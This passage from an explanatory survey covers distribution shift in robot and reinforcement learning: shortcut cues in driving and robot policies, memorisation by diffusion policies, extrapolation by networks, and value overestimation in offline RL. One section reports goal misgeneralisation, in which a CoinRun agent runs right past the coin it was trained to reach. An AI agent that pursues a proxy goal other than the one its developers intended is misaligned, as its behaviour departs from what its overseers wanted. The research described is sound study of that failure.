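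In a more realistic setting, Codevilla, López and colleagues found that cars stopped and did not start again (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). Their policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn right". In the training recordings, a stationary car was almost always still stationary a moment later, so the policy learned to associate low speed with no throttle. They called this the *inertia problem*, and attributed a failure to it when the car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out.

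Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator. Policies trained on more hours failed more often through inertia, where the car stops and doesn't start again. In most conditions, policies trained on 10 hours performed best overall. The additional hours came from the same town and contained mostly the same kinds of driving, so they strengthened the association between being stopped and staying stopped.

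The network needed the speed input because a single image does not show whether the car needs to brake. Codevilla and colleagues therefore kept it, but also trained the network to predict the speed from the image, so that it would learn visual signs of when a car should be moving. Some cars still got stuck, but the change raised the success rate in an unfamiliar town and weather from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. The last gain is uncertain, because success in dense traffic varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

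### Is it confusion about causes, or feedback?

Spencer and colleagues accept that these failures happen but reject the causal explanation. Strictly, a *confounder* is a hidden variable that affects both the cue and the action. They found none in the benchmarks of de Haan and colleagues, because the policy could observe everything relevant. In the brake-light example, the images show both the pedestrian and the light. At the start of each stop, the pedestrian is there and the driver brakes, but the light is still off. A policy that follows the light gets all of these images wrong, so with enough of them and a network able to fit them, training would favour a policy that responds to the pedestrian. On this view, the policy fails because it has too little data or too limited a network, and its few remaining errors are concentrated where feedback makes them compound.

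Imitation problems can be divided into three regimes by whether the policy class contains the expert's policy and whether the recordings cover the states the learned policy will reach.

| Regime | Can the policy match the expert? | Do the recordings cover its states? | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Plain cloning with enough data |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, if only rarely | Recordings and a simulator |
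| Hard | No | No | Repeated questions to the expert |

In the middle regime, coverage means that the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Plain cloning then loses at most the smaller of CμεH and εH². In the cup arm example, with ε = 0.001, H = 500 and easily repaired mistakes (μ = 1), C = 10 gives a bound of 5 steps instead of 250.

Spencer and colleagues proposed a method called ALICE to remove the factor C. It runs the policy in a simulator, estimates how much more often the policy visits each recorded state than the expert did, and weights the training loss by that ratio. If the estimates are accurate, the bound becomes μεH, where ε is now the weighted error. They could not show a practical benefit, because plain cloning already did well on the standard benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 4,605 on HalfCheetah against the expert's 4,487, and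 3,258 on Hopper against 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and report that it gave reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks.

If the recordings leave out the driver's reason for braking, even a policy that fits them perfectly can rely on the wrong cue. Suppose the driver sometimes brakes for a siren that the camera can't record. The brake light is then the best evidence in the image that the siren is still sounding, so the policy will use it, and more recordings of the same kind would not help.

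This suggests testing a policy that keeps the cue in its input, uses a network large enough to represent the expert, and is trained on more and more recordings that include many starts and stops. If limited data or a limited network causes the problem, this policy should catch up with the one trained without the cue. If the expert is acting on information hidden from the policy, the gap should remain however much data is added.

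The existing results do not settle the matter. In some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, the extra cue only raised the number of demonstrations needed, as Spencer and colleagues would predict. In others, the policy with the cue still had not caught up with the policy without it, even on the largest dataset. Codevilla and colleagues' policies got stuck more often when trained on more data, but the additional data lacked variety. Their demonstrator was also a program that had access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so it may have acted on things the camera did not show. I think that Spencer and colleagues are probably right about the small benchmarks, and that real driving, with human experts and partial views, is more likely to involve reasons for the expert's actions that the policy cannot observe.

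### Shortcuts in robot policies

Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Engineers build them on models pre-trained on images and text. VLAs are trained on much more data than the policies in the experiments above, but more data alone does not remove misleading cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in recordings from different laboratories.

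Xing and colleagues trace such errors to the way the collection is put together. Each laboratory films its own few tasks from its own few viewpoints, so the look of a scene gives away which tasks are likely. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, they measure the link between task and viewpoint on a scale from 0 to 1 as

4 / (D + 4)

where D adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each sub-dataset, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each, D = 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely and the policy can ignore the instruction. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, D = 8 and the link falls to a third. It falls further if the sub-datasets share tasks or viewpoints.

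An experiment on a real arm tested this with two cameras and π0, a widely used VLA. In the training data, one object and its instruction appeared only with the first camera, and another object and instruction only with the second. With the cameras swapped, the policy succeeded in only 20% of trials and often carried out the task that had been paired with that camera in training. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 75%, and the policy no longer carried out the wrong task. These demonstrations added data as well as variety, so either could have contributed to the gain. However, adding computer-generated views from the opposite camera, with no new demonstrations, also raised success, to 55%. The experiment was small, and it does not show which cues the policies trained on the full collection rely on.

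Adding variety to the training data can also make generalisation worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but used each viewpoint for only one task. Success on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, because the viewpoint alone was now enough to identify the task.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar faults in policies that score above 90% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny changes in where the objects start. Zhou and colleagues made larger changes to the objects, positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings, and ran 50 rollouts per task with three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5.

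In one task, a policy was told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When a can of alphabet soup took the bottle's place, the policy grasped the soup. When the bottle was removed altogether, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When the instruction was replaced with "xxx" or random letters, the arm moved almost exactly as before. Changing the positions of objects reduced measured success the most. OpenVLA and π0 always failed once an object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. On one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did.

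Zhou and colleagues infer that the policies rely on "rote memorization" of action sequences and layouts, but some of the observations support this better than others. If each training scene comes with one instruction, a policy can fit the data without using the words, so its unchanged behaviour when given "xxx" shows a shortcut but not a stored movement. The demonstrations also never included a case where the right response was to do nothing. Grasping at the empty spot is better evidence that the policy relies on a remembered location, but it might steer there from wherever the arm is rather than replay a fixed sequence. Pushing the arm off course halfway through the movement would help to distinguish these two possibilities. The 38% for π0.5 also means that it cannot always be replaying one path.

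The paper is also inconsistent about how the policies respond to language. Its introduction describes severe sensitivity to small rewordings, which is hard to reconcile with policies that ignore the instruction. Elsewhere, Zhou and colleagues write more cautiously that the policies "may rely heavily on superficial regularities", which the evidence supports.

### Competent, but heading for the wrong target

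A policy can pick up a misleading cue without learning from recordings. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by trial and error on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The computer generated many different levels, but always put the coin at the right-hand end.

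Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually passing the coin on the way. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent remains capable in the new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one in training. In an ordinary failure of capability, the agent would instead get stuck or run into an enemy.

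The "goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and more than one description can fit. Running to the right and running towards the wall at the end look the same in training, but further experiments favoured the first. The agent did not ignore the coin completely, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

Feedback might explain the stuck car, but it cannot explain this failure in the same way, because the agent experienced the consequences of its own actions throughout training. A driver trained that way would soon learn not to wait for the brake light. But running right was never a mistake in any of the agent's training levels. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent failed much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading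 the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

The correction is not always so easy. In one maze, an agent had to find cheese in the top right corner. It kept heading for the corner even after the cheese began to appear in other places nearby, and stopped only when the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. In another maze, the target was a yellow line. When the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, although the training reward had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape.

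## What does a controller do between and beyond its examples?

A policy that relies on the right cues must still output an action when a cue takes a value that no recording contains. If the cup arm steers its gripper by the cup's position, its training data contain the correct action only for positions where a demonstrator placed the cup. Its actions for other positions depend on the type of network and how engineers trained it.

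### Straight lines and constants

Many neural networks consist of layers of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its inputs with learned weights, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A graph of a unit's output against one input is therefore a straight line with a single bend. A whole network produces a chain of straight segments with finitely many bends, so beyond the last bend in any direction, the output continues in a straight line.

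Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that plain feedforward ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin, where all inputs are zero. They therefore cannot extrapolate most nonlinear functions.

Suppose a network fits y = x² perfectly for x between −1 and 1, and continues along the tangent beyond x = 1. The slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, so at x = 3 the network outputs 1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5, while the correct value is 9. Its error beyond x = 1 is (x − 1)², which is 0.25 at x = 1.5 and 1 at x = 2. A real network's slope would differ slightly from the tangent's, but no straight line can stay close to the curve for long. Straight lines cause much smaller errors between examples. A network that joined training points 0.5 apart with straight lines would never be wrong by more than 0.0625 between them.

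A car's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed. If a car needs 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h, it needs about 45 metres from 90 km/h. A network that learned only from speeds up to 30 km/h and then followed the tangent would predict 25 metres. An engineer who knows the physics can avoid this error by giving the network the squared speed as an input. Braking distance is roughly proportional to squared speed, so extending the line gives the correct answer.

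*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes a different pattern. As inputs move further from the training distribution, a network's predictions often converge towards a fixed value, which is often close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. If training minimises squared error, that is the average of the correct outputs. For y = x² with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average is 1/3. A network that predicted 1/3 at x = 3 would be wrong by almost 9, about twice as much as the tangent.

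If an image classifier had to guess without seeing the image, its best prediction would be the frequency of each class in the training data. A classifier becomes less confident as its predictions move towards these frequencies, which contradicts the common belief that networks are confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The paper cites measurements by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who found that classifiers tend to be less confident on OOD images.

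The two patterns are compatible, since a constant is a straight line with zero slope, but they suit different inputs. A plain ReLU network can be expected to continue linearly when a numerical input keeps growing, such as a speed above any in the recordings. Camera pixels have a maximum brightness, so an unfamiliar image can't keep moving further from the training images in the same way. It may instead contain little that the network's learned features respond to. The output would then depend mostly on the constants in the network's last layers, which is one way a drift towards a fixed value could arise. This drift is only a tendency, so an engineer can't count on it for a particular policy.

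When a policy is trained to clone demonstrators by minimising squared error, and its input doesn't indicate which action to take, the best output is the average of the recorded actions. This may be an action that no demonstrator would take. For example, if half of them steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the average steers straight into it.

### Thirty cups and a picture of a cat

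Diffusion policies seem to behave differently. Engineers typically train these networks of over 100 million parameters on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. They usually continue until error is low on the training data but high on held-out data. In most of machine learning this signals overfitting and predicts poor results in use, yet diffusion policies trained this way work well. To explain this, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that a diffusion policy memorises its training actions. In use, they proposed, it finds the training image most similar to the current one and replays the action chunk that went with it.

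To test this, He and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to make a robot arm grasp a cup. They used one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions, spread evenly over the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. With only one demonstration per position, the policy had no choice between different ways of reaching the same cup. It received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the arm's wrist. After confirming that it could grasp the cup at all 30 positions, they gave it four kinds of unfamiliar input.

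| What the researchers changed | What a policy that generalises should do |
|---|---|
| They put the cup midway between demonstrated positions | Blend the neighbouring demonstrations |
| They moved the cup slowly through the empty square | Blend to some extent, with the worst results in the middle |
| They moved the cup gradually out of the fixed camera's view | Get steadily worse |
| They left the cup at a demonstrated position but changed the lighting, added objects such as a hammer, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog | Get worse as the disturbance grows, and act erratically for the cat and dog |

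Instead, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of the training sequences in every case. When the cup stood between demonstrated positions, the policy produced the sequence for one of the four nearest positions. When the fixed camera's image was unfamiliar, the policy tended to produce the same one or two sequences. This resembles the drift towards a constant, because the output no longer varies much with the input, but here the output was close to a real demonstration instead of an average. The average cup position would have been near the empty square, where no demonstrator had reached.

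He and colleagues measured replay with a similarity score,

S = 1 − s(τ⁽ʳ⁾, τ⁽¹⁾) / s(τ⁽¹⁾, τ⁽²⁾)

Here τ⁽ʳ⁾ is the sequence the policy produced, τ⁽¹⁾ is the closest training sequence, τ⁽²⁾ is the second closest, and s is the average distance between matching points on two sequences. If the policy's sequence is on average 2 millimetres from the closest training sequence, and the two training sequences are 40 millimetres apart, then S = 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. A sequence halfway between the two training sequences would score 0.5. With the altered images, the diffusion policy's scores stayed close to 1.

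In two simulated tasks with 196 training demonstrations each, the policy scored an average of 0.88 for moving a can and 0.82 for fitting a square ring onto a peg. Its paths deviated from the closest demonstration by an average of 2.0 and 4.4 millimetres, respectively.

The score divides by the distance between two recordings, so sparse data raise it. A path 10 millimetres from the closest recording scores 0.9 if the next recording is 100 millimetres away, but 0.5 if it is 20 millimetres away. The small deviations in millimetres are therefore better evidence of replay than the scores alone.

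A high score also does not mean that the policy did the right thing, and He and colleagues do not claim that the replayed actions were effective. They tried seven altered scenes in which the cup stayed at a demonstrated position, so one of the recordings was correct. The policy replayed that recording in five scenes and a wrong one in the other two. The cat and dog pictures were a less extreme test than they sound, because they replaced only the fixed camera's image, while the wrist camera still showed the real scene.

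Replay is likely to be least useful between demonstrated positions. If those positions formed a 10-centimetre grid, a cup in the centre of four of them would be about 7 centimetres from each, more than many grippers could make up for. The policy takes new images after every chunk and can switch to a different recording, but that will not help if every recording ends at a demonstrated position.

### Why would a large network memorise?

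He and colleagues attribute the replay to training a large network on a small dataset. To illustrate this, they trained small diffusion models to generate points on the outline of a star. A network with about 400 parameters produced erratic points when trained on 3,000 examples, and rounded the star off to a hexagon when trained on 100,000. A network with about 9.5 million parameters mostly reproduced its training points when trained on 3,000 examples, and drew the whole star correctly when trained on 100,000.

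On other shapes, the large network filled in short gaps between neighbouring training points, even with the small dataset. Memorisation is therefore a matter of degree, and a diffusion policy with enough demonstrations might start to interpolate. He and colleagues think robotics can't yet reach that stage, because it is hard to collect demonstrations that cover the possible movements densely and evenly.

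They also tried to show that a diffusion policy needs to overfit. They held back a third of their demonstrations and measured the policy's error on them during training. The error was lowest after about 650 training steps, but at that point the policy still could not reproduce its training demonstrations. Stopping there, as is usually advised, would have produced a poor policy.

This shows that held-out error is a bad signal for when to stop training, but it is weaker evidence that a policy can only succeed by memorising. There are so few cup positions that many held-out demonstrations reach for a place far from any in the training set. A policy can only get these right by interpolating, so one that replays its training demonstrations will have a high held-out error, however well it performs at the positions it was trained on.

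### A lookup table that does the same job

If a diffusion policy only looks up recorded actions, a lookup table should be able to replace it. He et al. built one, the *Action Lookup Table* (ALT). It uses a small image network, pre-trained on ordinary photographs, to turn each recorded moment into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. They trained the network to produce similar embeddings for two altered copies of the same moment and dissimilar embeddings for different moments. ALT then stores each embedding with its place in the recordings.

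In use, ALT computes the embedding of the current camera images and finds the most similar stored embedding. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the highest similarity is below a threshold γ, ALT flags the input as OOD and the robot takes a safe fallback action. Otherwise, the robot executes the recorded actions that followed the matching moment.

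For comparison, the researchers also used a K-D tree, a standard search method, to find the recording with the most similar pixels.

| | Finds the right recording for a known position | Completes the task at known positions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | 100% | 63.3% | about 0.09 s |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | about 2.65 s |
| ALT (images only, γ = 0.75) | 100% | 100% | about 0.009 s |

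ALT matched the diffusion policy's success rate at the demonstrated positions, was about 300 times faster, and took up 45.5 megabytes instead of 5.3 gigabytes. ALT cannot produce new actions, so its success means that the task does not require them when the cup is at a known position. Together with the measured replay, the equal success rates make it likely, though not certain, that the diffusion policy works in the same way.

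The pixel comparison always found the right recording but still failed more than a third of the time on the real robot. This may be because live images never match the recorded ones exactly, and comparing raw pixels gives irrelevant differences as much weight as relevant ones. If so, the robustness of a replay policy depends largely on how it compares images.

Because ALT jumps from one recording to another, it also falls outside the exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, which covers only policies that respond smoothly to the state. It still isn't safe, because a small change in the image can switch it to the wrong recording.

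The alarm is a simple example of a run-time monitor, and its usefulness depends on the threshold. With γ = 0.75, ALT found the right recording in five of the seven altered scenes, including both scenes where the diffusion policy had replayed a wrong one, and raised the alarm in the other two. With γ = 0.9, it raised the alarm in all seven. Raising the threshold does not change which recording matches best, so at least five of those seven alarms would have stopped the robot when it was about to choose the right recording.

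Seven scenes are too few to estimate how often either setting would be wrong. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* acknowledges that the threshold and other settings needed careful tuning, and that the results may not hold for larger datasets.

### Do other policies replay too?

The ICLR 2026 version of the work, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, compares the diffusion policy with two others on the same data. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which also predicts chunks of actions, interpolated between the recorded actions but coped poorly with OOD inputs. GR00T, a VLA with substantial pre-training, interpolated and remained robust. He and colleagues are slightly more cautious about GR00T in their conference slides, where they describe its behaviour on OOD inputs as a mixture of interpolation and memorisation.

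The comparison suggests a trade-off for policies trained only on a small dataset. A policy that blends recordings can reach for a cup between two known positions, but a strange image may lead it to a blend that makes no sense. A policy that replays recordings always makes a sensible movement, though possibly for a cup that is somewhere else. He and colleagues credit GR00T's result to pre-training, which may have let it avoid the trade-off. However, GR00T also differs from the other two policies in other ways, so a test of the same network with and without pre-training would be more convincing.

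In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) studied the success of diffusion policies by comparing two families of policies on 28 common behaviour-cloning benchmarks. The inputs ranged from exact states to camera images and language. A *regression policy* outputs its action directly and is trained to minimise the distance between that action and the expert's. A *generative policy*, such as a diffusion policy or the closely related *flow policy*, turns random noise into an action over several steps.

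Fitting the whole distribution of expert actions seems to matter less to the advantage of generative policies than most researchers had believed. The usual explanation is that experts solve the same task in different ways, and that a generative policy can represent all of them while a regression policy averages them, as in the example of the obstacle. Pan and colleagues tested the components of generative policies separately and found that the most important factor was the combination of injected noise and a computation in several steps, each with its own training target. They then built a regression policy with only two steps and report that it essentially matched the flow policies.

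Results from He and colleagues suggest the same thing. Their diffusion policy succeeded with only one demonstration per cup position, which gave it no variety of expert behaviour to represent. They attribute the variation in a diffusion policy's actions to slight randomness in which recording it selects.

The two studies might also be describing the same mechanism. If each step of a generative policy moves a rough draft closer to the kind of action an expert would take, the extra steps would keep the final action close to an expert's even when the observation is unfamiliar. A lookup table has this property by design because it contains only expert actions. Success rates cannot confirm this account because they do not measure how close a policy's actions are to the recorded ones. A direct test would be to train the two-step policy and an ordinary regression policy on the 30 cup demonstrations,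 show both policies the cat, and compute their similarity scores. If the account is correct, the two-step policy should score much higher.

Neither study shows that an iterative policy can work out a new action for a new situation. An action can resemble an expert's and still be the wrong one, as it was in two of the seven altered scenes. Pan and colleagues' benchmarks include LIBERO, whose test scenes hardly differ from its training scenes, so success there is weak evidence of how a policy would perform in unfamiliar conditions.

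### How much can a change in conditions cost?

A mathematical bound gives an upper limit on the damage from a shift without requiring any knowledge of how the policy chooses its actions. It uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here, it is the smallest possible average distance between paired situations when each situation in training is paired with one in use.

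Suppose the condition that varies is the weight of the cup, in units of 100 grams, and the cost of a rollout is how many centimetres the cup slips in the gripper. If every cup in use is 20 grams heavier than its counterpart in training, the distance between the two distributions is 0.2. Suppose also that changing the weight by one unit changes the cost by at most L = 0.5. Within each pair, the costs then differ by at most 0.5 times the difference in weight. Averaged over all pairs, the difference is at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the cups slip at most 0.1 centimetres further on average. In general,

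mean cost in use ≤ mean cost in training + L × Wasserstein distance

The bound covers only the mean. The distance would also be 0.2 if one cup in ten became 200 grams heavier and the rest kept their weight. The mean slip would still rise by at most 0.1 centimetres, but each heavier cup could slip a centimetre further.

An engineer needs both numbers to use the bound, and the training data alone provide neither. The distance depends on the conditions in which the robot will work, and laboratory recordings do not show how heavy the cups in a particular kitchen are. Statistical methods can estimate a different distance, which is how far a sample is likely to lie from the distribution it came from.

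L limits how steeply the cost can change anywhere, including at untested weights. Trials at 200 and 300 grams show only the average rate at which the cost changes between those weights, and L must be at least that large. It could be larger, because the grip might fail suddenly at 350 grams. If the cost is 1 for a dropped cup and 0 otherwise, a single gram can change it from 0 to 1, and there may be no finite L.

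Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, show what a guarantee looks like when these numbers come from elsewhere. Their method combines the Wasserstein bound with *PAC-Bayesian* theory, which uses a finite number of trials to bound the average cost of a whole distribution of controllers. An engineer chooses a distribution P over controllers before seeing the data, and a new distribution Q afterwards. The engineer also chooses a radius ρ, the largest Wasserstein distance that the guarantee should cover. With probability at least 1 − δ over the n training samples, the worst expected cost within that radius, averaged over the controllers in Q, is at most

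mean training cost + Lρ + √( 2σ²(KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

Here L and σ² are averages over the controllers in Q. The quantity σ² bounds how much a controller's cost varies between samples, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far the engineer moved from the original choice of controllers after seeing the data.

The square root covers the uncertainty that comes from having only n samples. With σ = 0.2, KL(Q‖P) = 5 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.10 for 101 samples and about 0.035 for 1,001. The term Lρ covers the shift. With L = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, it is 0.1 in both cases because it does not depend on n. More samples from the training conditions reduce the uncertainty about the cost in those conditions, but they do not reduce the allowance for a shift away from them.

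Earlier PAC-Bayesian work on control also covered shifts, but its penalty was the same for every controller. Here the penalty depends on each controller's own L, so the method can favour controllers that are less sensitive to their conditions. Suppose controller A has a mean training cost of 0.30 and L = 0.5, and controller B has a mean training cost of 0.33 and L = 0.2. Without the statistical term, A has the lower bound at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.2 the bound is 0.40 for A and 0.37 for B. The choice changes at ρ = 0.1, so it depends on the value of ρ, which the engineer has to set from knowledge of where the machine will work.

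Herceg and Antunes obtain L from a model of the machine. They consider linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the present state and the action, plus a disturbance. An engineer who knows this function can calculate how strongly disturbances affect the states and actions over the whole rollout under a given controller, which gives a valid L. No comparable calculation is available for an arm that steers by camera images and grips objects by friction. Measuring L near the training data could underestimate it, because a policy can become more sensitive further from the data. In the y = x² example, the error grows by 1 per unit of x at x = 1.5, but by 4 per unit at x = 3.

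## Why does offline reinforcement learning overrate actions missing from the data?

To improve on the recorded behaviour, offline reinforcement learning often has to estimate the value of actions that are not in the data. A network can only extrapolate these estimates. The algorithm then picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions that the network has overrated.

### How one wrong estimate spreads

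The *value function* Q(s, a) is the total future reward that a policy can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its usual rule afterwards. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Recordings contain the reward for each step but not these totals, so the algorithm has to work them out one step at a time. For a recorded step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the *Bellman update* moves the estimate of Q(s, a) towards

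r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all actions a′ that are possible in s′. Repeated updates carry information about a reward back to the steps that led to it.

Suppose the cup arm's gripper is beside the cup. Some demonstrators closed it slowly, which is worth 1.0, and others closed it quickly, which is worth 0.8. Nobody tried to scoop the cup up from below. Scooping is worth 0.2, but the network has no data on it and estimates 1.5. The update uses the maximum estimate, so with γ = 0.99 and no reward in between, the previous state receives 1.485 instead of the correct 0.99. The state before that receives 1.470. The policy learns to move to this position and scoop.

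This can happen even when the estimates are correct on average. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0.2, and the network is equally likely to estimate each at 1.5 or −1.1. Its average error is zero, but if the errors are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one action is estimated at 1.5, and the maximum selects that estimate.

An arm that learned through live interaction would try scooping, get an average reward of about 0.2, and lower its estimate. Overestimates can be useful there because they make the arm try new actions. The fixed dataset contains no record of scooping, so no observed reward corrects the estimate of 1.5.

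### The same data, a worse policy

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with DDPG, an algorithm in which one network estimates values and another learns to choose actions with high estimates. They trained DDPG on three kinds of recordings without letting it control the robot. These included recordings of another DDPG agent's whole training run, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety, and recordings of a fully trained expert. With all three kinds, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had made the recordings.

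In the remaining experiment, which is the most informative, two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm and from the same growing set of recordings, but only one controlled the robot. The other did worse in every trial. When the agent in control overrated an action, it tried the action and the result went into the data, whereas the actions that the other agent overrated might never appear there.

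An offline agent trained on expert recordings also failed to learn the task. It soon learned to take actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew without limit. Recordings that contain only good actions provide no evidence that other actions are bad.

### Staying close to the recorded actions

Some remedies keep the policy near the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, *Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), trains a second network to generate actions like those recorded in a given state. BCQ draws several, adjusts each slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. For the cup arm, it would mostly compare slow and quick closing, so the 1.5 estimate for scooping would rarely enter the maximum. BCQ amounts to behaviour cloning if it draws a single action and leaves it unadjusted, and it becomes ordinary value learning again if draws and adjustments are unlimited.

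BCQ was the only method that matched or outperformed the policy that collected the data in all of Fujimoto and colleagues' tasks, although cloning did better on pure expert data. In one task, that policy acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its actions the rest of the time, and BCQ did far better than it. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy collected all the data, existing offline methods, including those in BCQ's family, failed to outperform that policy.

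*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) avoids unrecorded actions while it learns values, as Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* It replaces the maximum with an *expectile*, an average over recorded actions that gives a larger weight, τ, to values above the estimate. If slow and quick closing are equally common and τ = 0.9, the state's value is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. This is close to the value of the best recorded action, and the calculation doesn't use the estimate for scooping.

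These methods give up the chance of finding a much better action that nobody recorded. If the true value of scooping were 1.5, IQL's value for the state would still be 0.98. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that such methods are too cautious when the data lack the best actions, which is likely when actions are continuous.

### Lowering the value of the others

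The other family lets the algorithm consider every action but lowers the estimates for those missing from the data. The standard example is *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a term to the usual training loss:

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions ]

The sum runs over all actions, and the whole term is averaged over the recorded states. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so training lowers whichever estimates are highest. The second part raises the estimates for recorded actions, and α sets the strength of both. If the two ways of closing the gripper are equally common, one small training step changes the estimates in these proportions:

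| Action | Estimate | Share of recordings | Effect of the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close slowly | 1.0 | 50% | raised by 0.21 |
| Close quickly | 0.8 | 50% | raised by 0.26 |
| Scoop | 1.5 | 0% | lowered by 0.48 |

The ordinary loss moves the estimates for the two recorded actions back towards their Bellman targets. Scooping has no target of its own, so its estimate keeps falling unless the network's estimates for similar actions prevent this.

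Kumar and colleagues proved that for a version of this loss with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. Individual actions can still be overrated. The proof also assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the data, which is not true of scooping. In tests, CQL often achieved two to five times the reward of earlier offline methods, and on several datasets recorded by people it was the only one to outperform plain cloning.

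CQL loses accuracy because it lowers the estimates for good unrecorded actions as well as bad ones, and an α that is too large makes the policy overly conservative. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this excess pessimism by computing each target from several consecutive recorded steps, which ties the target more closely to what the recorded policy achieved. They report consistent gains over single-step methods on D4RL, a standard set of simulated tasks.

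At least for new situations, the amount of pessimism may matter less than which actions it applies to. Suppose the recordings show many grasps on the left of the table and only one on the right. CQL will then lower the estimated values of different actions on the two sides, although the best grasp relative to the cup is the same. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) proves that if the pessimism respects symmetries like the one between the two sides, a policy can remain optimal in new situations however large the pessimism is. It also gives cases in which mild but uneven pessimism guarantees a bad policy in new situations. The proofs assume infinitely wide networks, and the symmetric result also requires the best action's estimated value to exceed the others by a large enough margin.

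They tested the idea on a simulated two-jointed arm, training it with its shoulder at four angles a quarter-turn apart and testing it at other angles. With symmetric values, the arm stayed close to optimal even when the pessimism was ten times the largest possible reward. With asymmetric values, more pessimism made the arm perform worse. For both IQL and CQL, the most effective correction was to penalise the policy for acting differently in rotated copies of the same state. An engineer has to know the symmetry to apply this penalty, and a cluttered kitchen has few exact symmetries.

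### When a planner exploits its model

A planner that chooses between action sequences with a learned dynamics model can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it compares 1,000 ways of moving the cup, the model is accurate for 990 of them, and the highest score among those is 1.0. If the model wrongly predicts a score of 1.5 for one of the other ten, the planner chooses that one. A model with a low average error can therefore produce bad plans, and a wider search makes the planner more likely to encounter such an overestimate.

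*Differentiable Tree Search Network* (2024) describes this overestimation in tree search. The search reaches states where the model generalises poorly and assigns values that are too high, which distorts the estimates for the first action.

Planning can also involve unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions. The Bellman update evaluates unfamiliar actions, but always in a state s′ from the recordings, as Kumar and colleagues point out. A planner feeds the model's predicted states back into the model, so errors compound along the plan.

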